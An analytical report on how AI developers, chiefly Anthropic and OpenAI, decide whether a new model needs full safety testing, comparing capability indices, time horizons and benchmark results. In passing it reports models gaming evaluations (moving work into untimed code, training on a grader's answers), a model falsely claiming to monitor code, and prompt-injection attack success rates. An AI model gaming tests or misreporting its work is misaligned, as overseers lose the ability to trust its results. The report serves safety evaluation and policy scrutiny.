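Anthropic began using its own version of the index with Mythos Preview. It fitted this version to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models link the two sets of data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated scores for three models from 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, which was 1.4 points above its predecessor, Opus 4.7 (154.1), and 2.8 below the strongest model, Mythos Preview (158.3). The text gives no margin of error for any of these scores. Other things being equal, cutting the number of evaluations from 25 to 11 makes the random error about one and a half times as large.

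For Mythos Preview's launch, Anthropic drew error bars and called them "quite large", mainly because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the model. To draw the bars, the company recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that held 95% of the results. This shows how much the score depends on particular benchmarks, but it probably understates the uncertainty, because the recalculations share most of their data and so give similar results. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the tests produces only about half as much variation as drawing a new set of the same size.

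The newest published interval is also wide. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 from 46 evaluations, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends 7 points above the estimate and less than 4 below it. This is expected when a model does well on nearly everything, because easy tests can rule out low ability but can't measure how strong the model is. Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 described the model's AI research abilities as "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1. With an interval almost 11 points wide, it would be hard to be much more exact from the index alone.

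The order of two models can still be informative when their scores have wide intervals. If both take the same tests, an unusually easy test raises both scores, and part of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may therefore be more certain than either score. Anthropic could check this by recalculating the gap in each of the 100 rounds and reporting how often it changes sign or exceeds a chosen size. A comparative trigger depends on the interval for this gap, which would take almost no extra work to publish.

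Anthropic introduced the index mainly to see whether progress was speeding up. It fitted one line to its earlier leading models and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. Depending on where the lines met, progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before. The company attributed the change to human research and warned that it might not last. Epoch AI points out that a method that allows only one change in slope suits a sudden acceleration better than a gradual one.

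Some readers of the index convert a jump in score into months of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of Mythos Preview, does so in its title. Months are easier to grasp than index points, but the conversion depends on what rate of progress is considered normal. A 4-point gain is six months of progress at 8 points a year and three months at 16. If progress speeds up and the new rate is used, the same difference in capability converts to fewer months.

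### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, or sometimes a stricter level such as 80%.

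Suppose an older model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is four hours. If a new model's 50% horizon is eight hours, the horizon has doubled, which is easier to understand than a gain of 3 points on an index. But the new model might still manage 80% only on one-hour tasks, in which case the 80% horizon hasn't changed. Which level matters depends on the danger. Occasional success may be enough for a person who can check the model's work and try again, but a plan with many steps that all have to work needs reliability.

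A horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. Developers mostly use software and research tasks, where they can score the result automatically, and an eight-hour horizon in programming is weak evidence of how a model would do on eight-hour laboratory tasks.

Anthropic has used task length as a fixed level rather than as a measure of the difference between models. Its 2025 policy treated the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as an early checkpoint towards automated AI research. The company also converted scores on individual tests into hours of human work. On the code-speed task above, a 4-fold speedup counted as one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup as eight hours and a 300-fold speedup as forty. Opus 4.5 scored 252-fold and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 190-fold with the standard scaffold, so by this measure the newer model fell below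 the eight-hour mark. A developer that relied on this task alone to trigger full testing would have found no progress between the two models.

Time horizons saturate when a model completes most of the longest tasks. If the longest task takes sixteen hours and a model succeeds at 70% of tasks that long, its 50% horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how the evaluator extends the curve. On the code-speed task, Mythos Preview's 399-fold result was past the last marker, so it can only be translated as more than forty hours of human work. Longer tasks would fix this but are slow to prepare, because each attempt at a forty-hour task takes a person a working week.

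An evaluator can run only a few tasks this long. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days before the model's release, emphasizing difficult, lengthy work. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR was trying to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, not to check a particular threshold in the company's policies. Five tasks can help with that question, but they are too few to measure a modest gap between two models precisely.

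### Comparing test by test

The oldest method is to put the two models' scores side by side. This keeps the detail that an index averages away, and anyone can check it. But it produces many small comparisons, which may give different results for how large the difference is, or even for which model is ahead. Four results that Anthropic published for the same three models show this. The last column gives Opus 4.8's gain over Opus 4.7 as a share of Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.7.

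| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 | 33% |
| CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 57% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 | 29% |
| Virology questions with images | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.57 | None: Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 |

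Opus 4.8 scored closer to Mythos Preview than to its own predecessor on CyberGym, but Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench. Both are cybersecurity tests, and the three models rank in the same order on each. The gaps may differ partly because strong models score closer to the maximum on CyberGym, which compresses the differences between them. The tests also measure different skills, since reproducing a flaw is only one step towards a working attack.

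Test conditions can also change how models rank. The CyberGym scores above come from models without their usual safeguards. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1% of the flaws and Opus 4.8 only 1.0%, so the more capable model looked much weaker.

The choice of metric can also change which model appears more capable. In one biology test, models predicted how well different RNA sequences would perform a function, and the score was the correlation between their predictions and the laboratory results. Across all sequences, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview scored 0.768. Among the top 5% of sequences, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview scored 0.214, so Opus 4.8 ranked the best candidates no better than chance. Anthropic argued that the top-5% score matters more because a real project would develop only the best candidates. That is a good reason, but it would be more convincing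 if Anthropic had chosen the metric before it knew which model scored higher on each.

A score can be misleading even when the metric is correct. In a task that measured how much a model could speed up a training program, Mythos Preview moved the work into a part of the program that wasn't timed. In a forecasting task, it found the answers that the grader used and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the invalid attempts and had people check the top scores. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of working memory when they could handle a million, and it retested Opus 4.6. If the bug had gone unnoticed, the baseline model's score could have been too low, making the new model's lead look larger than it was.

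When models reach the top score on a test, the measured difference between them shrinks towards zero even if the real one is growing. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in all ten attempts at each. A later model can at best tie with it, and a tie wouldn't show which is more dangerous. This is a particular problem for a comparative trigger, because the developer would also see no gap if the new model really were no better. A saturated test can still show that an older, weaker model fell short, but it can't support the claim that a new model is no more capable than a strong one.

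Developers can replace saturated tests, but the new scores can't be compared directly with older results. Anthropic dropped Cybench from the Opus 4.8 system card and added ExploitBench and another new test. In AI research, it first stopped reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1, because they no longer separated recent models. By Mythos 5.1, it had stopped running the old automated set altogether. In one newer test, CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on this test, although it had described the two Mythos models as comparable on AI research overall. If Anthropic judged which model was strongest by CoBench alone, it would have to compare its next release with Opus 5.

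## What happened when Anthropic judged a model to be no great advance?

In August 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.1 was too close to Claude Opus 4 to need full testing. In May 2026 it made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4.8, because a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had just gone through the full tests. Anthropic made the first decision under its "notably more capable" rule. It had dropped that rule before the second decision, but it still chose which tests to run by comparing models.

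### Opus 4.1: exempt, but tested anyway

According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither criterion for a "notably more capable" model. Its effective compute was less than four times that of Opus 4, and less than six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The second finding needs little proof, since Anthropic had published the Opus 4 system card only in May. The company gave no figure for the first.

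The policy therefore required no further testing, but Anthropic ran a set of automated tests voluntarily, to track progress and check its assumptions. It left out every test that needed human participants, including uplift trials, expert red-teaming and its staff survey. It also skipped tests that earlier models had saturated and asked no government partners to test the model before release. These are some of the results:

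| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| First long virology exercise | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second long virology exercise | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Making a piece of code run faster | 72.7-fold | 58.5-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.99-fold | 2.84-fold |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.625 | 0.425 |
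| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |

The last three rows before the hacking challenges come from a group of six AI research tasks. Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on five of them. On the sixth, writing a compiler, it passed more basic checks but fewer advanced ones. Anthropic called the two models' performance similar and attributed the lower scores to ordinary fluctuation. That is plausible, but such fluctuation can also hide a small improvement.

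The word "voluntary" is a little odd here, because Anthropic's rule defined the first criterion by performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. The company therefore needed such tests to know that Opus 4.1 was exempt from further testing. It did not say which tests it had used for that decision, or convert any score into effective compute. No score rose dramatically, but readers can't check how far the model was from a fourfold gain in effective compute.

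If Anthropic had misjudged Opus 4.1, the mistake would probably have done little harm. Anthropic released the model with the same stronger safeguards it had already applied to Opus 4 as a precaution, and the model's scores stayed below the next thresholds on every test that could still distinguish models.

### The sabotage-report promise

Three months later, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.5 had performed strongly enough to need a comprehensive assessment. It concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic could no longer show this easily with benchmarks, because Opus 4.5 had just reached the cutoff scores it used to rule out that ability. The company relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fill such a role.

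Anthropic promised sabotage risk reports for later models because of this problem. In these reports, the company argues that the risk of a model pursuing its own goals is acceptable, either because the model behaves safely enough or because the company monitors it well enough. The policy would have required this argument once a model crossed the threshold, so by writing it early, the company could comply without first settling whether the model had crossed.

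Anthropic did not write a full report for Opus 4.5. It had already written one for Opus 4, and a preliminary audit suggested that Opus 4.5 misbehaved less often, so the company believed it could make at least as strong an argument for the newer model. This was a carried-over conclusion, in which a safety finding about one model is applied to another, though here the finding concerned behaviour rather than ability.

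The promise covered "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic restated this as "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February, it corrected "all future models" to "all future frontier models", saying it wanted to mirror the original wording accurately, but it still left out "clearly".

The words "frontier" and "clearly" both narrow the promise. Small, cheap models eventually overtake most flagship models, so without "frontier", one would need a report as soon as it overtook Opus 4.5. Even the slightest improvement would be enough without "clearly". Neither word mattered for Opus 4.6, which was better than Opus 4.5 in almost every respect. Under the original wording, the company still has to judge a capability gap, but comparing two models it has on hand is usually easier than deciding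 whether one of them could replace a researcher.

### Mythos Preview raises the ceiling

In April 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as a real advance and ran its full set of biological and chemical evaluations, including expert red-teaming and uplift trials. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and telling good hypotheses from bad. Anthropic published a separate analysis of the model's alignment risk, which it rated very low but higher than for any earlier model.

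Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of the model's jump in cyber ability. A limited group of organisations that defend important software used it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview within that programme, initially for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

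When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to the public on 28 May, most people could not use the company's strongest model. Anthropic compared the two models and found that Opus 4.8 did "not advance the capability frontier".

### Opus 4.8: automated tests only

Because of this finding, Anthropic limited its chemical and biological testing to automated evaluations, with no expert red-teaming, uplift trials or other tests that needed many people. For AI research, it ran no new staff survey and wrote that its two main conclusions about Mythos Preview "carry over directly". The conclusions were that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

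The policy no longer called for this use of the comparison. Nor did it require a new risk analysis, because version 3.3, which took effect two days before the Opus 4.8 card appeared, had made Mythos Preview part of the baseline. The company published an analysis of Opus 4.8 anyway, with most of the scores side by side:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology exercise | 0.77 | 0.81 |
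| Second long virology exercise | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening, out of 10 pathogens | 7 | 0 |
| RNA: function of the best sequence designed | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA: function of the median sequence designed | 6.84 | 8.98 |
| RNA: prediction across all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA: prediction among the top 5% | −0.029 | 0.214 |
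| Predicting whether viral shells assemble, by reasoning alone | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Mythos Preview also did better in the four other versions of the viral-shell test. On nine broader life-science evaluations, Opus 4.8 was ahead on one, level on one and behind on seven. These results are good evidence that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model in biology.

Anthropic had less evidence on chemistry. It did no dedicated chemical-weapons red-teaming, and used the biology tests and a single evaluation in organic chemistry to argue that its findings on Mythos Preview set an upper limit.

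To assess Opus 4.8 on AI research, Anthropic relied on its employees' experience and on its capability index, which placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It published five examples, drawn from about 5,600 work sessions, in which Opus 4.8 fell short of a competent researcher. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring proposed code changes when nothing was running. Anthropic acknowledged that such examples show only that the model can't replace researchers. A model with glaring weaknesses could still speed up their work dramatically.

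### The two tests on which Opus 4.8 did better

The DNA-screening test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had used a reasonable approach that the automated grader wrongly penalised.

The detailed scores are consistent with this. On the test's five criteria, Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8 on two, the same on two and much lower on one (0.09 against 0.46). A grading error on that last criterion could have made a strong attempt count as a failure. Anthropic did not publish a corrected score. If the grader was wrong, the company had no valid comparison of the two models on this skill.

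Anthropic also said the result would not have changed its decision, because the test concerns known weapons and the company already treated its recent models as able to provide significant help with those. It therefore applied strong safeguards to Opus 4.8 whatever the score, and had put its effort into better tests for novel weapons instead.

The RNA result matters more because it concerns novel weapons. Opus 4.8 predicted the function of RNA sequences slightly better than Mythos Preview overall, and better than 90% of the human experts who had taken the test. Anthropic discounted this because of the top-5% score, a metric it had not reported in earlier system cards. Besides the practical reason already described for using this metric, Anthropic noted that it separated recent models more clearly.

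The metric may still be the wrong one, but Anthropic's conclusion doesn't depend on it. In the second part of the original test, models designed their own sequences, and Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Its lead in prediction was also small, at 0.018 over eight attempts per model.

### What the missing human tests might have found

Six months earlier, Anthropic's testing of Opus 4.5 had shown that automated tests can miss an improvement. On a set of automated biology tasks, the model did as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better. But in an expert uplift trial, Anthropic found it meaningfully more helpful than previous models, with participants scoring substantially higher and making fewer critical errors.

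Opus 4.8 was in a different position because Mythos Preview, the model it was compared with, beat it on most tests. Human trials would have had to reverse that ranking, not just widen a lead. Opus 4.8's greater honesty is one thing that could have reversed it. In an evaluation of whether models report honestly on their own coding work, it was dishonest about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview. Someone working in an unfamiliar field might get more use from a slightly weaker assistant that admits its mistakes. It is unclear whether this would matter in a laboratory, but an uplift trial could detect an effect of this kind that a multiple-choice test would miss.

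### Influence campaigns and hijacked computers

Opus 4.8 was ahead of Mythos Preview in at least one dangerous skill outside the areas that the policy covers. Anthropic tested whether its models could run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. It used "helpful-only" versions, which have had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

| Share of success criteria met | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
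|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging a candidate's voters | 57.1% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Inflaming divisions within a country | 46.8% | 55.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 scored 13 to 14 percentage points higher than Mythos Preview in both scenarios. Most of its improvement came from recovering after setbacks, such as suspended accounts, rather than from writing better propaganda. Anthropic thought the model would still need a lot of human direction. The normal version refused the tasks almost immediately.

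Even so, the result undercuts the idea that one model's abilities can set an upper limit on another's in every area. Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's capability index but did only slightly better in the first scenario and worse in the second, so general ability was a poor guide to this skill. The result had no bearing on the formal comparison, because the policy covers weapons, misalignment and automated research but not political manipulation.

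Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads while working, such as a web page, so that the model will follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic tested models that were operating a computer, giving an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. When the models reasoned before acting and Anthropic's extra safeguards were on, the attacker succeeded at least once in eight cases against Opus 4.8, three against Mythos Preview and two against Opus 4.7.

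There were only fourteen cases, but the success rate per attempt shows the same pattern: 5.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.6% for Opus 4.7 and 0.3% for Mythos Preview. In its summary, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings but said that its safeguards close the gap in practice. The safeguards did close the gap in web browsers, where attacks on the protected Opus 4.8 succeeded in at most 0.5% of attempts, but not in computer use.

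A capability test would not reveal this problem, because it measures skills and being easy to fool is a weakness. A less capable model can be riskier if it is easier to turn against its user.

### Does "no more capable" have to be true of everything?

A published review of the system card argued that Anthropic's reasoning works only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in every relevant area. The reviewer pointed to the two biological tests on which Opus 4.8 scored higher, and doubted that the comparison could support a decision to skip tests.

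Taken literally, this standard would be too strict. Suppose a new model is weaker in every respect but has a 10% probability of coming out ahead on any one test by chance. Over ten independent tests, the probability that it comes out ahead at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A developer that required it to come out behind on every test would therefore send most such models to full testing. A few reversals are to be expected, so the decision should depend on how large they are and whether they involve a dangerous skill.

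By that standard, the RNA reversal was small, and the original design scores showed the opposite. The DNA-screening reversal was far too large to be chance, and the case for ignoring it depends on Anthropic's account of a faulty grader. The influence-campaign lead was large and consistent, but the company had already decided to leave this skill out of the comparison.

The same reviewer objected that Anthropic had reworded the threshold for novel weapons after testing Mythos Preview, and another called the change a weakening of the policy. A model met the old threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. It meets the new one if it can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording clarified what it had always meant. By August, its *Risk Report* (2026) was listing an "updated threshold".

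Both reviewers thought the new threshold was harder to reach. That seems right about the help a model must give, but the new threshold requires less damage. The old one concerned weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model could in principle cross either threshold without crossing the other.

The new threshold is harder to meet in some respects, but it sets a lower bar for damage, so a model below the old threshold could be above the new one. This weakened the argument about Opus 4.8. Anthropic answered that its reasons for clearing Mythos Preview apply under both wordings. This is believable, since a model with poor scientific judgment would make a poor substitute for a leading specialist, but the company did not repeat the human tests with the new wording in mind.

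The second reviewer was less troubled by the skipped tests themselves. They accepted that Opus 4.8 was unlikely to add much biological risk, but wanted Anthropic to keep running human tests to stay in practice. They also warned of a pattern in which a company holds back a model as too dangerous, then uses it to justify taking fewer precautions with the next one. The reviewer did not think this had happened here, because Anthropic's concern about Mythos Preview was its cyber ability rather than its biological ability.

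For people who could use only public models, Opus 4.7 was a more relevant baseline than Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 was sometimes a large advance on that baseline. In a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 produced a fully working attack in 8.8% of attempts. That was more than seven times Opus 4.7's rate of 1.2%, but far below Mythos Preview's 70.8%.

Anthropic did take wider access into account for misalignment. It examined two risks that had not applied to Mythos Preview: sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments. It judged that the improvement over Opus 4.7 was too small to raise either risk significantly.

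On the whole, Anthropic had a reasonable case for testing Opus 4.8 less. It had fully tested a stronger model only weeks before, and it published the awkward scores along with its reasons for discounting them. The case was strongest for biology, where the company had many direct comparisons, and weakest for chemistry, where it had almost none.

Anthropic soon gave Opus 4.8, which had not been through the human tests, a role that made its testing more important. Twelve days after the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic released Fable 5, which was stronger than any model it had previously offered to the public. As a safeguard, Anthropic sent queries on some topics to Opus 4.8 instead of letting Fable 5 answer them.

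### Models treated as equals or advances

In September 2026, Anthropic compared its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, with Mythos 5.1, which was about as strong. Besides the modest differences in biology and chemistry already mentioned, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card.

The company had outsiders test the model before release rather than relying on the comparison alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design as a second evaluator, in addition to METR.

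On the same launch page, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "a major step up from Opus 5". This is consistent with the system card, which used a different baseline. Opus 5.5 was a large advance on Opus 5 but roughly level with the best model the company had released.

Conclusions about an older model can also change after a developer has applied them to a newer one. In May, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Opus 4.8 "very low", based largely on its analysis of Mythos Preview. By September, in the card for Mythos 5.1, it had raised its overall assessment from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain after disclosing incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not because of a gain in capability. Any earlier rating that relied on the same assumptions deserves the same extra doubt, even though the models have not changed.

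Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, was a clearer advance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgrade in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision. METR (2026) put it more strongly, calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results a tester can check. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so METR's baseline was the same one Anthropic had used for Opus 5.5.

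METR based this judgment mainly on the model-training contest it had also used for Opus 5.5, along with information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. It made these observations on 23 September, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and almost seven weeks before it released Mythos 5.2. Outside testers therefore already had access to an early version of a much more capable model when the public got Opus 5.5, which was roughly equal to the previous best.

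Even for this advance, Anthropic built on its earlier analysis. Mowshowitz describes the card's section on alignment risk as "a delta", an account of what had changed since the last assessment. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 remained below the threshold for novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

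## How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide when to test again?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, first based their testing rules on effective compute. Both dropped their numerical thresholds in 2025. Each now describes in words which releases need testing, and someone at the company has to decide whether a given model fits the description.

### OpenAI's twofold interval

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

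A twofold interval means frequent testing. If a company trains a model with 100 times the effective compute of its last one and tests at every doubling, it will test six times during the run (at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the old level). It would test three times under Anthropic's fourfold rule and twice under the sixfold rule that Google DeepMind adopted in 2024.

A short interval makes a surprise between tests less likely, but it is harder to measure. On the invented scale used earlier, a doubling adds 3 points, not much more than the 2-point error. OpenAI did not explain how it would measure effective compute or which model it would count the doubling from.

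The second occasion covered progress that a compute figure might not reflect. In OpenAI's example, staff discover a much better prompting technique and redo their forecasts. They find that a model still in training will probably reach the highest level of cyber risk within six months, so they send an urgent report to the company's leaders. The company has learned more about what its models can do without releasing a new one.

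OpenAI also applied the framework's consequences when risk rose in any one category, because abilities in different fields may not improve at the same rate.

### The list that replaced it

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no compute interval for retesting. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk, while one that reaches Critical could create a new kind of threat.

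The framework applies to any new or updated release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already address. (A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal argument that its protections are good enough.) OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company
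- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A distilled model is a smaller one trained on the outputs of a larger one.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and has chosen in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold is near. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming and wet-lab studies.

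Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic used automated tests to compare a new model with an old one, whereas OpenAI compares the new model's scores with fixed levels. OpenAI makes any comparison with an older model earlier, when it decides whether its framework covers the release. If that is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

The word "unexpectedly" makes the last example hard to apply. Whether a gain is unexpected depends on the company's own forecast, so a large improvement that OpenAI had planned would not fit the example, although the general rule might still cover it. The company would also have trouble discovering an unexpected gain without running some tests first, and the framework doesn't specify which ones.

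According to a footnote, if OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions it makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing that model will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This applies even if the original model was just below High.

The exemption for risks that OpenAI has already addressed is easier to defend. If a model has reached High in biology and has the required safeguards, proving that its successor is also High would change nothing, and only the Critical threshold would still matter. But this holds only if the old safeguards work equally well on the new model.

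OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the 2025 revision but did not mention that it had dropped the twofold interval. Mowshowitz warned at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the list was incomplete. The framework's introduction suggests a reason for dropping the interval. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. It wanted tests it could run at that pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

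### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework. It did not issue a system card for the model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model.

GPT-4.1 was a large advance on GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it was meant to improve on. It scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while GPT-4o scored 33.2%. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that such gains made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing it has done.

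A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller defence. He wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, in intelligence. He said the safety considerations were therefore substantial but different from those for a frontier model.

Heidecke and the critics used different baselines. GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4o but, in OpenAI's judgment, no better than o3. o3 is the more useful comparison for deciding whether GPT-4.1 was dangerous, because OpenAI had tested o3 and found it below High in all three areas. If GPT-4.1 was no more capable than o3 in those areas, it was below High too.

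This argument has two weaknesses. OpenAI didn't publish the o3 results until 16 April, after GPT-4.1 came out, so nobody outside the company could have checked the comparison on release day. The argument also relies on a general ranking of "intelligence", which can't settle how the models compare on three specific dangers. GPT-4.1 could read about a million tokens at once, roughly five times as many as o3, so it was ahead in at least one respect, though that probably added little danger.

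OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 in May, on a new web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. The results covered refusals of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), factual errors, and how well the model put its operator's instructions ahead of a user's. They did not cover the dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so they couldn't support the claim that GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than o3.

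Owain Evans, an AI researcher at Oxford, had meanwhile reported that GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to give hostile or deceptive answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, a problem that no capability ranking would have revealed.

OpenAI may have run the tests on GPT-4.1 even though it published no system card. The 2023 framework, still in force on the release date, required new evaluations after a twofold gain in effective compute, but it didn't require a system card for each model. OpenAI published no effective-compute figure for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule applied. Under the 2025 framework, the company promises to publish its results for "major deployments", but OpenAI again decides what counts as major.

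### How OpenAI documents updates

More recently, OpenAI has mostly published a document for each update, often as an attachment to an earlier card. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two previous models. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card as an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). When it updated those two models two weeks later, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). For GPT-6.1 Terra, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

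An addendum can still include new ratings. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, it rated both again in all three areas. It treated them as High in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement, and kept its existing safeguards.

Specialised models need more than a general comparison, because their training is meant to make them unusually good at one thing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for biological research, lists eight evaluations of biological and chemical ability, including troubleshooting laboratory work and predicting whether a coronavirus can enter cells. The addendum also has sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement. A week later, OpenAI released a cybersecurity model with its own system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls the model "a major leap in security research".

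Earlier in 2026, OpenAI left a gap when it published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the more powerful version. Test results from the weaker model can't set an upper limit on the stronger model's capabilities.

### GPT-6.2 compared with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model", although the version number suggests a modest update. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, so the company didn't need to decide whether Astra's gain was large or unexpected before testing it.

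It rated the two models separately. Both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra also met the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model OpenAI had released externally to do so, while Sol did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these verdicts and goes through the changes since GPT-6 Astra:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
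|---|---|
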